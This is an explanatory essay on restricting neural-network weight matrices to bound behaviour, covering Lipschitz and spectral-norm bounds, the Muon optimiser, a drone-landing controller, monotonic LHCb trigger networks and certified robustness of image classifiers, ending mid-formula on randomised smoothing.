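# Constraining the Weights of Neural Networks to Bound Their Behaviour

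## What a limit on weights can and cannot say about behaviour

A neural network computes its output using a large set of learned numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well on examples, and they are then fixed. Developers can read every weight, but they can observe behaviour only on the inputs they try. Several research programmes therefore restrict the weights, hoping that a limit anyone can check will also constrain behaviour on untested inputs. The nine cases considered here range from small networks that help land a drone to language models with more than a trillion weights. In each case, the restriction applies directly to matrices of weights. Whether it also limits behaviour depends on what "behaviour" means and on how strong the mathematical link is between the weights and that behaviour.

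### Matrices and how far they stretch

Most weights are entries in matrices. A typical layer takes a vector, multiplies it by a matrix and passes the result through a simple fixed function such as ReLU, which replaces negative entries with zero. A network's activations are the vectors it computes on the way from input to output. They change with the input, while the weights stay the same.

The matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends the vector (1, 1) to (3, 3), which points the same way and is three times as long. It sends (1, −1) to itself. Every other vector is a combination of these two, and W stretches it by a factor between 1 and 3. For example, W sends (1, 0), which has length 1, to (2, 1), which has length about 2.24. The factors 3 and 1 are the singular values of W. The largest singular value is called the spectral norm, and it is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector.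 It can't be read from any single weight (the largest entry of W is 2), but a short iterative calculation finds it even for large matrices.

### Why the bounds of successive layers multiply

A function has a Lipschitz bound K if moving the input by a distance d moves the output by at most K times d, wherever the input starts. The smallest such K is the function's Lipschitz constant. For multiplication by a matrix, the constant is the matrix's spectral norm (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025, *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*). ReLU has constant 1, because it never moves two numbers further apart.

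When layers are applied in sequence, their bounds multiply. If the first layer can at most double a distance and the second can at most triple it, the two together can multiply it by at most six. With 24 matrices of spectral norm 2, the bound is 2 to the power 24, or about 17 million. With norm 1 it is 1, and with norm 0.9 it is about 0.08, which means that the outputs for any two inputs are less than a tenth as far apart as the inputs were. In a deep network, modest differences in the norm of each matrix therefore produce enormous differences in the bound. A very tight bound also makes inputs harder to distinguish, because it forces their outputs close together. In the extreme case, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 0 returns the same output for every input and is useless.

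The product of the spectral norms is an upper limit that real inputs may never come near. Suppose one matrix doubles the first coordinate of a vector and halves the second, and the next matrix does the reverse. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4, yet together they return every vector unchanged. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) showed that the product is exact only when the direction each layer stretches most reaches the next layer as the direction that layer stretches most, and that in practice these directions tend not to align. In an idealised case with random directions and one dominant singular value per matrix, the product is too high by a factor of about π for each activation function between two matrices, or about 100 for five matrices.

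Measured gaps between the product bound and observed sensitivity can be far larger. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) trained a small classifier on two-dimensional data, where they could sample the whole input region densely. The product bound was 389, while the largest sensitivity they found was 144 with the densest sampling and 136 on the training points alone. In ResNet50, an image classifier with 50 layers, the product exceeded the largest sensitivity observed on a sample of images by about 40 orders of magnitude. To check for higher sensitivity beyond ordinary images, they blended the images to which a smaller network of the same family responded most strongly. Sensitivity rose by less than a factor of two. This is good evidence about typical inputs and their neighbours, but not proof, since sampling can miss the worst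 case.

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two layers, so no known algorithm can do it in reasonable time for every large network. For three-layer ReLU networks, even approximating the constant within any given factor is NP-hard, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025). There are better upper bounds than the product of the layers' norms, which *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) ranks worst among the bounds it compares. Still, a guarantee for every input usually requires accepting a bound above the true value. A small product therefore proves that no small change to any input can cause a large change in the output, but a large product doesn't show whether such a change exists. A bound too loose to exclude any outcome that could occur is called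 vacuous.

### What transformers add

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, which a stack of layers then updates. Three parts of the transformer complicate the simple product.

Attention updates each token's vector with a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, where the weights depend on how well pairs of vectors match. Because the match is a product of two activations, its sensitivity grows with their size, and standard attention has no Lipschitz bound that holds for all inputs. Training alone does not keep the match small. *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* (2026) reports the spectral norm of the combined matrix used to compute the match in four older open models. Averaged over layers, the norm was 4.9 in Mistral-7B and 584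 in Llama-2-70B.

A residual connection adds a block's output to its input, so that information can pass through many layers without loss. The bounds add too, so a block with constant 1 plus an unchanged copy of the input has a bound of 2, and 24 such blocks again give a factor of 17 million, even though no block stretches anything. Normalisation layers rescale each activation vector to a standard size. This keeps activations from growing during use, but it involves dividing by the vector's own size, so two tiny vectors that differ slightly can end up far apart. Newhouse and colleagues had to remove these layers and change the attention and residual steps to obtain any bound.

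### Ways to restrict the weights

A penalty pushes weights towards a preferred region without guaranteeing that they stay there. The most common penalty, weight decay, shrinks all weights by a small fixed proportion at each training step. It multiplies W by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and λ is the decay strength. A decay of one per cent turns the singular values 3 and 1 of the example matrix into 2.97 and 0.99. If the rest of the training step adds more to the norm than the decay removes, the norm still grows.

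Rescaling or projecting the weights after each training step gives a hard constraint. If the step carries a matrix outside the permitted set, the correction brings it back before the next step. Corrections that enforce the same limit can produce different matrices. The example matrix has singular values of 3 and 1. With a limit of 2 on the spectral norm, rescaling multiplies the whole matrix by two thirds, giving singular values of 2 and 0.67, while capping lowers only the value that is too large, giving 2 and 1. Projection onto the Stiefel manifold, the set of matrices whose singular values all equal one, would give 1 and 1. *Modular Manifolds*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues for steps that already run along the permitted surface, because a step that points off it loses part of its length in the correction, and the learning rate then no longer indicates how far the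 weights moved.

The correction is unnecessary if the parameterisation cannot leave the set. Training then adjusts free numbers, and a formula turns any values of those numbers into a permitted matrix. The simplest example is a rotation in the plane, where training can change the angle freely and both singular values remain 1. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses a related method in a language model with 1.6 trillion weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a small matrix that mixes parallel copies of the activations between layers. A procedure makes every entry of this matrix positive, then normalises the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. Once all rows and columns sum to 1, the spectral norm cannot exceed 1. This limit does not apply to the much larger matrices inside the layers.

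Forcing some weights to zero limits how many can be nonzero, but not how large the rest can be. Each zero removes a connection, so an output cannot depend on an input if no chain of remaining connections joins them. The zeros do not cap how much a layer can stretch its input, and adding one can even increase the stretching. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has a spectral norm of about 1.41, and replacing the −1 with 0 raises it to about 1.62.

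The last kind of restriction limits the distance from a starting model. It is used in fine-tuning, which is further training of a trained model on narrower data. Developers can cap or penalise the difference between the new and old weight matrices, or confine it to a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small trainable matrix added to a frozen one. An adapter restricts the directions in which the weights can change but does not by itself limit how far they move. This kind of limit can preserve only what the starting model already did, including its faults.

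### Muon, and a penalty that becomes a constraint

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024. It is an optimiser, a rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Muon keeps a running average of a matrix's gradients, sets the singular values of that average to roughly one, multiplies by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights. In the ideal case, a step therefore changes what the layer does by at most the learning rate in spectral norm, as *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) puts it. Computing exact singular values takes a lot of computation, so Muon applies a polynomial a few times instead. Very small singular values do not reach one this way, a limitation that *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) examines. In the usual setup, described in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), Muon updates the matrices of the hidden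 layers and AdamW, the older standard optimiser, updates everything else.

When the size of each update is known, weight decay limits the spectral norm of a weight matrix. Each step adds at most η to the norm and removes the proportion ηλ of it, and the two balance when the norm is 1/λ. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, proved that a matrix that starts above this level approaches it exponentially fast and, once below, stays below. The proof assumes singular values of exactly one, so an approximation that overshoots weakens the cap. The cap is also looser in practice because the large language models Moonlight, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 use a version of Muon that multiplies the update by a factor that grows with the size of the matrix (*MeqMuon*, 2026). For a matrix 4,096 wide, with Kimi K2's setting of 0.2 and a weight decay of 0.1, the balance falls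 at a norm of 128 instead of 10. This still limits the matrix, but the product of many such limits would be too large to tell us much about the network.

### Five meanings of behaviour

Researchers in this field use "behaviour" to mean at least five different things. For each of the nine cases, we should ask which of these the restriction bounds, and whether the bound has been proved or only shown by experiment.

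A Lipschitz bound directly describes how a network responds to small changes in its input. If the bound K is small, two nearby images must receive similar scores. The guarantee is only as useful as the measure of distance between inputs. Pixel values can change slightly, but text has no equally natural small change. For example, inserting the word "not" is a short edit that should change the answer.

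How much a network's output changes when its weights change matters when a developer takes a training step, fine-tunes a model or stores its weights with fewer digits. If the change to a single matrix has spectral norm 0.01 and the incoming vector has length 1, that matrix's output moves by at most 0.01. Thinking Machines uses this inequality to decide how large updates may be. Later layers can magnify the movement. If 23 more matrices of spectral norm 2 follow, the bound on the change in the final output is about 84,000. A limit on the distance between two models' weights therefore gives a useful guarantee about their outputs only if the layers' own norms are also limited.

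Training is stable when activations and gradients stay in a workable range and the error keeps falling without sudden jumps. Developers constrain the matrices of language models in large part for this stability, and also to control the relative size of updates more easily. A constraint can keep training stable even when the bound for the whole network is vacuous, because training needs only the activations that actually occur to stay moderate. Stability describes the training process, so a run that never diverges is no evidence about what the finished model will do for its users.

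Some statistical bounds on how much worse a network will do on new examples than on its training examples depend on the norms of its weight matrices. These bounds apply to average error on data drawn from the same source as the training data, so a network can satisfy them and still fail badly on a particular input or on inputs of a new kind.

When most people ask how a language model behaves, they mean whether it refuses a request for help with a weapon, tells the truth, or follows its developer's instructions. Spectral norms don't measure any of this. A Lipschitz bound guarantees that similar inputs receive similar outputs, but a model that gave the same harmful reply to every request would satisfy even the strictest bound. Connecting a limit on weights to this kind of behaviour requires further evidence, for example that a model which refused weapon requests before fine-tuning still refuses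 them when its weights have changed only slightly.

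## Drone landing and particle-physics triggers: small networks with guarantees

Engineers can turn a Lipschitz bound into a guarantee about a physical system only if they know how sharply the network's output can change before the system stops behaving as required. They could work this out for a drone that lands with the help of a neural network, and for the software that decides which particle collisions to record at a CERN experiment.

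### Predicting the force on a landing drone

Close to the ground, the air that a drone's rotors push down interacts with the surface, which increases lift and reduces drag. A controller that ignores this ground effect struggles to bring the drone all the way down. The established formulas for the effect assume steady airflow, which is rare in practice. *Neural Lander* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2018) instead trained a network with four hidden layers to predict the missing force. Its input is 12 numbers describing the drone's height, velocity, orientation and motor commands, and its output is the three components of the force. The training data came from just under six minutes of human-piloted flight. During training, spectral normalisation (dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm and rescaling it) kept the product of the norms at a chosen bound.

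The controller first calculates the total force that would bring the drone back to its planned path. It then subtracts the force that the network predicts the air will supply, and the motors have to provide the rest. But the predicted force itself depends on the motor speeds. The motor command u, which consists of the squared speeds of the four motors, therefore appears on both sides of the equation:

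B u = η(u)

Here B is the matrix that converts motor commands into thrust and torque, and η(u) is the thrust and torque required, given the aerodynamic force predicted for the command u. Because η contains a neural network, there is no simple way to isolate u.

Shi and colleagues solve it by repeated substitution. At each time step, the controller feeds the previous command into the network and uses the resulting prediction to calculate the new command. Whether the commands settle depends on how strongly the prediction reacts to them. For example, the equation u = 10 − 0.5u has the solution 6.67, to two decimal places. Starting from 0, substitution gives 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and 6.88, and the error halves each time. The equation u = 10 − 2u also has a solution, about 3.33, but substitution from 0 gives 10, −10, 30 and −50, and the error doubles each time.

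For the drone, the factor that must stay below 1 is the network's Lipschitz constant L multiplied by the spectral norm of the inverse of B. That norm is the largest change in the command that a one-unit change in thrust and torque can require. If the product is below 1, each substitution brings any two starting commands closer together, so they converge on a single solution. The hardware determines B, so the engineers can calculate how small L has to be.

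This first proof holds the drone's position and velocity fixed. In flight both keep changing, and the controller always works with a prediction made for the previous command. The error from using this outdated prediction is at most L times the difference between the old and new commands. Shi and colleagues assume that this difference is at most a small number ρ times the tracking error, a combination of the errors in position and velocity. The controller's feedback reduces the tracking error in proportion to its gain k, while the outdated prediction can increase it in proportion to Lρ at most. If k is larger than Lρ, the tracking error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than

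ε / (k − Lρ)

where ε is the largest error in the network's force prediction. A smaller L therefore both speeds up the convergence and reduces the error that remains, as long as the predictions stay equally good.

Spectral normalisation does not guarantee that the network's predictions are accurate. A network that predicted zero force everywhere would satisfy any bound, but the entire ground effect would be part of ε. Shi and colleagues assume that ε is bounded, and support this with the general observation that networks predict well on data similar to their training data. They argue that ρ is small because the motors respond more than 5,000 times a second and the position controller only about ten times, which gives the commands time to settle. The theorem thus guarantees that the drone stays near its path if the predictions are accurate enough, which only flight tests can show.

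In take-off and landing tests with a 1.47 kg drone, a baseline controller that assumed no aerodynamic force had a height error of 0.13 m. Adding the network reduced this error to zero and cut sideways drift by as much as 90 per cent. In a second test, the drone flew an elliptical path partly over a table, so the ground effect began and ended abruptly at the table's edge. The network reduced the height error in this test from 0.153 m to 0.027 m. A linear model used in place of the network also reduced the height error, but not enough to land the drone.

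Shi and colleagues observed that the network could cause unexpected commands that led to a crash when it was trained without spectral normalisation. They give no crash rates, so this is weak evidence about how often an unconstrained network would fail. Their maps of the predicted force suggest why it might. At descent speeds of 1 to 2 metres per second, which the training data did not cover, the normalised network's predictions were much smoother than the unconstrained network's.

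*Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022) deals with wind that changes during flight. A network trained on 12 minutes of flight data learns features of the airflow that all wind conditions share. During flight, the controller adjusts only the linear coefficients that combine these features, so ordinary control theory can still be used to analyse the adaptation. In a wind tunnel, in winds of up to 12.1 metres per second, the drone followed its path with substantially smaller errors than under leading nonlinear and adaptive controllers. The robustness guarantee again rests on a proof that the system is exponentially stable.

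### Why a trigger should keep unusual collisions

At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second. The LHCb experiment there studies particles that contain beauty or charm quarks. Its detector produces about 4 terabytes of data a second, of which the experiment can store about 10 gigabytes. A two-stage software system called the trigger selects what to keep. Discarded events are lost for good (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023, *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system*).

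Particles with a beauty quark typically travel about a centimetre before they decay, so a decay some distance from the collision point suggests that one was present. But extremely distant decays are more often background, such as from particles hitting the detector material. Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, found in simulations that an unconstrained network learned to reject these very distant decays. This is the best way to collect as many beauty and charm decays as possible, but it throws away the longest-lived particles, which are often the most interesting. It would also throw away unknown particles with even longer lifetimes, which many proposed explanations of dark matter predict. Physicists can't include examples of every such particle in the training data.

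They therefore wanted a guarantee that, even outside the training data, a larger displacement or a higher momentum would never lower the score if everything else stayed the same. A function with this property is monotonic in those inputs.

### How a Lipschitz bound makes the score monotonic

Let g be a network with Lipschitz bound λ, where the distance between two inputs is the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates (the 1-norm). If one coordinate rises by d and the others stay the same, g can fall by at most λd. Adding λ times that coordinate to the output raises it by exactly λd, so the total can stay level or rise, but it cannot fall. Kitouni and colleagues do this for every input in a chosen set I:

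f(x) = g(x) + λ Σ xᵢ, summed over the inputs i in I

The slope of g in any single input lies between −λ and λ, so the slope of f in each chosen input lies between 0 and 2λ. If λ is 2 and g falls by 1.5 for each unit of displacement, f still rises by 0.5. Training can change g in any way that respects the bound, and f will remain monotonic.

If ordinary straight-line distance replaced the 1-norm, f would still never fall, but it couldn't represent some useful functions. For f to be flat in two chosen inputs at once, g has to fall at the full rate λ in both. Its combined slope would then be about 1.41λ, above the straight-line bound of λ. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023) explain in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* that under the 1-norm, each input has its own limit, independent of the others. Physicists can also rescale an input to make the score more or less sensitive to it.

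A flat region also requires g to reach its maximum slope. Constrained ReLU layers tend to prevent this because ReLU discards part of the signal. Nolte and colleagues instead use GroupSort, a function that sorts the numbers in a layer by size without shrinking any differences.

The bound on g comes from limiting the absolute values of the weights rather than their spectral norms. Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe one version in *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks*. In the first layer, each weight has a maximum absolute value. In later layers, the absolute values of the weights entering a node add up to at most a fixed limit, so the node's output changes by at most that limit times the largest change among its inputs. Multiplying the limits of all layers gives λ. These limits hold throughout training.

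The rule applies only when everything else stays the same, which limits what it can achieve. In the second stage of the trigger, one network examines pairs of particles and another examines groups of three. In the version that Delaney and colleagues describe, the pair network is monotonic in four of its nine inputs and the three-particle network in seven of its 17. These constrained inputs include a measure of displacement related to the decaying particle's flight distance, but not the flight distance itself. In simulations of a decay that was not in the training data, the constrained network kept more of the highly displaced candidates than an unconstrained one. Its efficiency (the share of wanted decays it keeps) still dropped at the largest displacements, because such candidates can look more like background in the unconstrained inputs.

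### The networks in operation

Schulte, Delaney and colleagues (2023), in *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3*, set λ to 1.75 for pairs and 2.0 for groups of three. They chose values small enough that shifting an input within the detector's measurement precision would not significantly change the score. With λ at 1.75, a shift of 0.1 in one rescaled input can change g by at most 0.175, and f by at most 0.35 if f is monotonic in that input.

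Kitouni and colleagues compared a constrained four-input network with an unconstrained network on simulations of 24 kinds of beauty decay and 17 kinds of charm decay. The constraints reduced efficiency only slightly. The constrained network also ran four times faster than the decision trees that LHCb had planned to use.

LHCb was already using the method to collect data in 2022, according to Nolte and colleagues. In July 2024, Delaney said that commissioning with that year's data was still in progress (*Applications of Lipschitz monotonic NNs to the LHCb Run 3 trigger system*, 2024). By the end of 2024, the trigger as a whole had recorded about as much data in one year as in the experiment's first two runs combined (*Feebly Interacting Particles*, 2025). The physicists have also changed which inputs the score must rise with. They kept this requirement for some inputs throughout Run 3, the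 data-taking period that began in 2022, but applied it to others, such as the transverse momentum of a group of three particles, only until 2024 (*Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes*, 2026).

Casais Vidal and colleagues provide the clearest test of what the Lipschitz bound contributes. They built two networks of about 500 weights each, one with five inputs to identify muons and one with six to identify electrons, and compared them with identical networks whose bounds were too loose to matter. Under normal conditions the constrained and unconstrained networks performed equally well, and small distortions of the detector hardly affected either. Under severe distortion the constrained networks did better. When the researchers simulated moving two muon stations 20 mm in opposite directions, the constrained network identified 83 per cent of muons and the unconstrained one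 75 per cent. When they simulated electrons producing particle showers 30 per cent wider than normal, the constrained network identified 81 per cent of electrons and the unconstrained one 76 per cent.

LHCb doesn't expect its muon stations to move nearly that far, so the bound is more a safeguard against unlikely shifts than an everyday improvement. A tighter bound would make the networks more robust to large distortions but worse at telling particles apart in normal conditions. Both networks now run stably in the first stage of the trigger, although the published comparisons use only simulated data.

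### What made the guarantees possible

The drone network has 12 inputs and the trigger networks have at most 17. Engineers chose each input and know what it measures, so they can judge the size of a difference between two sets of input values without using the network. At LHCb, the detector's precision provides a natural scale for these differences. For the drone, the relevant distance is between two motor commands, and the matrix B converts it into thrust and torque.

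In both cases, the engineers could also write the requirement as an inequality about slopes. The drone's commands converge if L times the norm of the inverse of B is below 1, and the trigger score is monotonic in a chosen input if its slope in that input is never negative. Limits on the weights can enforce both inequalities for every input. There is no comparable inequality for whether a force prediction is correct or a collision is worth keeping, so both teams had to test these by experiment or simulation.

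## Image classifiers with a certified radius

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and no engineer can work out in advance how each of them should affect the label. Limits on the weights can still guarantee that no change to an image below a certain size will alter the label the network gives it.

Researchers began looking for such guarantees after they discovered adversarial examples. These are images with changes, often too small for a person to see, that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the problem. Training on adversarial examples helps, but it gives no provable protection. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a survey of the field by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), describes how defences repeatedly work against known attacks and then fail against stronger or better-tuned ones.

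### From a lead in the scores to a safe distance

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose it gives an image 3 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and less for everything else. The answer can change only if another class's score reaches the cat score. The smallest change that makes "dog" tie with "cat" lowers the cat score by 0.5 and raises the dog score by 0.5. This moves the vector of scores by √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. If the network has a Lipschitz bound of 1, its scores can't move further than the image does, so the image must change by at least 0.71 before the answer can change.

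The same reasoning works for any lead m and any bound L. If the image moves by a distance d, the scores move by at most Ld. If the top score falls by a and a rival rises by b, then a² + b² is at most L²d², which means that a + b is at most √2 · L · d. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

d < m / (√2 · L)

This distance is the certified radius. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gives a full proof. Once L is known, finding the radius requires no extra pass through the network, because m can be read from the scores used to classify the image. By contrast, deciding exactly whether any harmful change exists within a given distance is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

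The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their colour values, with each value scaled from 0 to 1. The standard test radius is 36/255, or about 0.14. A change of this size could shift a single colour value by 36 of its 255 levels, or all 3,072 values by about two thirds of a level each. With m = 1 and L = 1, the certified radius of 0.71 is five times the standard radius, which a lead of 0.2 would be enough to certify.

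A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but not that it is correct. A network that confidently mistakes a cat for a dog will receive a certificate for "dog". Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network labels correctly.

### Why the constant means nothing without the lead

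Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing all of a classifier's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives it a constant of 1 without changing its answers. For example, scores of 30 and 20 with a constant of 10 become 3 and 2 with a constant of 1. The ranking of the classes stays the same for every image, including adversarial examples, so the network is exactly as accurate and as easy to fool as before. The lead shrinks by the same factor as the constant, so the certified radius is 0.71 in both cases.

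A large lead is also uninformative unless the constant is known. Brau and colleagues compared two classifiers on the same photograph. An unconstrained 56-layer network had a lead of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 to the photograph eliminated it. A network with a constant of at most 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

Restricting the weights is still useful because it gives developers a value of L that is reasonably close to the true one. For an ordinary network, they have only the product of the layers' bounds, which is usually far too high. In a small network that Tsuzuku and colleagues trained in the usual way, the median certified radius was 0.012, while the median change an attack needed to fool it was 0.97. After training designed to enlarge the certified radius, the median radius was 1.02, which is larger than the change that had typically fooled the ordinary network.

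Béthune and colleagues conclude that a 1-Lipschitz constraint need not make a classifier less accurate. The constraint limits how steeply the scores change, but the boundary between two classes can still take any shape. To demonstrate this, they assigned random labels to the images in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and trained a constrained network until it reproduced 99.96 per cent of the labels. This shows that the network can draw extremely complicated boundaries, but not that the images end up far from them, as a useful certificate requires.

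They attribute much of the poor accuracy of earlier constrained networks to the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The usual loss keeps falling as the leads grow, but a constrained network cannot enlarge its leads by scaling up all its scores, as an unconstrained one can. The remedy is to multiply the scores by a number called the temperature before calculating the loss. A high temperature favours accuracy, while a low one favours large leads even if more images are mislabelled. With a suitable temperature, a small constrained network reached 88.2 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs in ten classes.

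Some conflict between accuracy and certified radius is unavoidable. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are 0.2 apart, no classifier can label both correctly and certify both at a radius above 0.1, because the two certified regions would overlap.

### From Parseval networks to orthogonal layers

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, tried to keep the Lipschitz constant of every hidden layer at or below 1. After each training step, they made a second adjustment to each weight matrix W:

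W ← (1 + β) W − β W Wᵀ W

This adjustment turns a singular value s into (1 + β)s − βs³. With β = 0.5, 0.8 becomes 0.944 and 1.2 becomes 0.936, so both move closer to 1. A single adjustment does not bring them all the way to 1, and the next training step can move them away again, so the method is a penalty and gives no strict bound. In the residual connections, Cisse and colleagues also replaced the sum of a block's input and output with a weighted average, which leaves the bound at 1.

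Parseval networks matched the best accuracy of the time on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, and Cisse and colleagues found them more robust to attacks than ordinary networks. Tsuzuku and colleagues could not confirm the added robustness in their own test on house numbers. Under an attack with changes of size 0.2, a Parseval network kept 71 per cent accuracy and a network with ordinary weight decay kept 72 per cent. They suggest this was because the networks contained batch normalisation, which rescales activations and can cancel the limit on the weights, and because the method did nothing to enlarge the lead of the correct class's score over the others.

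*Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method that later kept the drone network's bound in place. The method was meant to make image generators easier to train. A generator is trained to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, classifies as real, while the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. This training is often unstable, and spectral normalisation of the discriminator's weights made it more stable. The generated images were as good as or better than those from earlier stabilisation methods.

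Tsuzuku and colleagues trained networks to increase the correct class's lead. During training, they add √2 · c · L to the score of every other class, where c is the radius they want to certify. The loss is low only if the correct class still has the highest score after this addition. If c is too large, the network that minimises the loss gives every image the same answer. On the house numbers, this training lowered clean accuracy from 98.3 to 96.4 per cent but raised accuracy under the attack of size 0.2 to 87 per cent. The provable radius remained small, with a median of just over 0.029. A modified network reached a median above 0.08, but its clean accuracy fell to 86 per cent.

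Part of the difficulty came from ReLU. For a large certified radius, the scores have to change as quickly as the bound allows between classes. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) showed that layers with limited spectral norms and ReLU can do this only by computing a linear function. A ReLU preserves the full slope only for positive inputs, which it returns unchanged.

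The absolute value of a number x is the simplest function that shows the problem. The first layer can map x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), which has the same length as x. ReLU then replaces the negative member with zero. A second layer of norm 1 can add the two members and divide by √2, but the result is |x|/2, which has half the permitted slope. Halving a score's slope halves its lead at a given distance from the boundary, and so halves the certified radius.

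GroupSort, the sorting function that the LHCb trigger networks also use, avoids this loss. It keeps both members of the pair and puts the larger first, which gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2 gives exactly |x|. Anil and colleagues proved that networks built from GroupSort and suitably limited matrices can approximate any Lipschitz function with a single output.

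ReLU can also work if the network has residual connections. For example, x + 2·ReLU(−x) equals |x|, which has slope 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that networks with residual layers of this general kind can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Whether they can do the same for functions with several outputs, such as a full set of class scores, remains an open question.

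The weight matrices can also keep the network's slope below the permitted limit. Spectral normalisation turns singular values of 3 and 1 into 1 and 0.33, so the network loses two thirds of any difference that lies in the second direction. Anil and colleagues therefore made all singular values equal to 1, which for a square matrix means that it is orthogonal. They repeated a Parseval-style adjustment two or three times at every training step, and 15 times or more at the end to make the bound strict. Orthogonal matrices treat all directions alike, so successive layers cannot be misaligned, which removes one cause of the gap between the product bound and the true constant.

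Most image networks use convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. Making the whole operation orthogonal is harder than adjusting the grid. *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (2021) introduced a method that uses the Fourier transform to break the convolution into a separate matrix for each spatial frequency. A formula called the Cayley transform then produces an orthogonal matrix from each one. The network must convert its activations to frequencies and back in every such layer.

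### Certified accuracy in 2026

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, removed the convolutions. They proved that a convolution on a single channel (one grid of activations) preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the grid and, if the weight is −1, reverses the signs of its values. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each of four directions, and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0 to 62.2 per cent.

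Each training step moves the matrices along the set of orthogonal matrices, using an approximation that takes little compute. A correction that takes more compute removes the accumulated error after each pass through the training data. This allowed Hu and colleagues to train networks with up to two billion weights, whereas most earlier certified networks had at most 32 million. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 as Hu and colleagues report them, in per cent.

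| Network | Weights | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley layers (2021) | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt, with generated training images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Increasing the number of weights from 64 million to 256 million improved clean accuracy but reduced certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training images, and adding artificially generated ones solved the problem. However, more data has diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 study in which certified accuracy rose by about 5 per cent each time the training set doubled.

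ImageNet, with larger photographs in 1,000 classes, is much harder. The LipNeXt network with two billion weights reached 57.0 per cent clean accuracy and 41.2 per cent certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. A second network of the same size, trained for a radius of 1, reached 41.0 per cent clean accuracy and 22.4 per cent certified accuracy at that radius, where the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison had reached 14.2 per cent. The gain at 36/255 was smaller, since the earlier BRONet had certified 40.7 per cent with only 86 million weights, though it used generated images and LipNeXt did not.

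The best unconstrained classifiers exceed 99 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 90 per cent on ImageNet, often after training on far larger image collections. Certified networks are now fairly close on CIFAR-10 but far behind on ImageNet. Larger networks may narrow the gap somewhat. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the width of LipNeXt's layers raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent, but increasing the depth from 64 to 128 layers did not improve it.

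These figures also depend on the software that calculates the certificates. The usual iterative method for finding a spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found implementation flaws in one widely used certifier. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42 per cent of test images of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that distance succeeded on an even larger share. LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers to save computation, so its bound also depends on rounding errors staying small.

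### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing can certify an image without restricting the weights at all. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the classifier on each and answers with the most common label. A small change to the image barely affects how often each label wins, because the noisy copies of the old and new images overlap heavily. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and the top two labels win with probabilities p and q, the certified radius is

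(σ / 2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p) − Ψ⁻¹(q))

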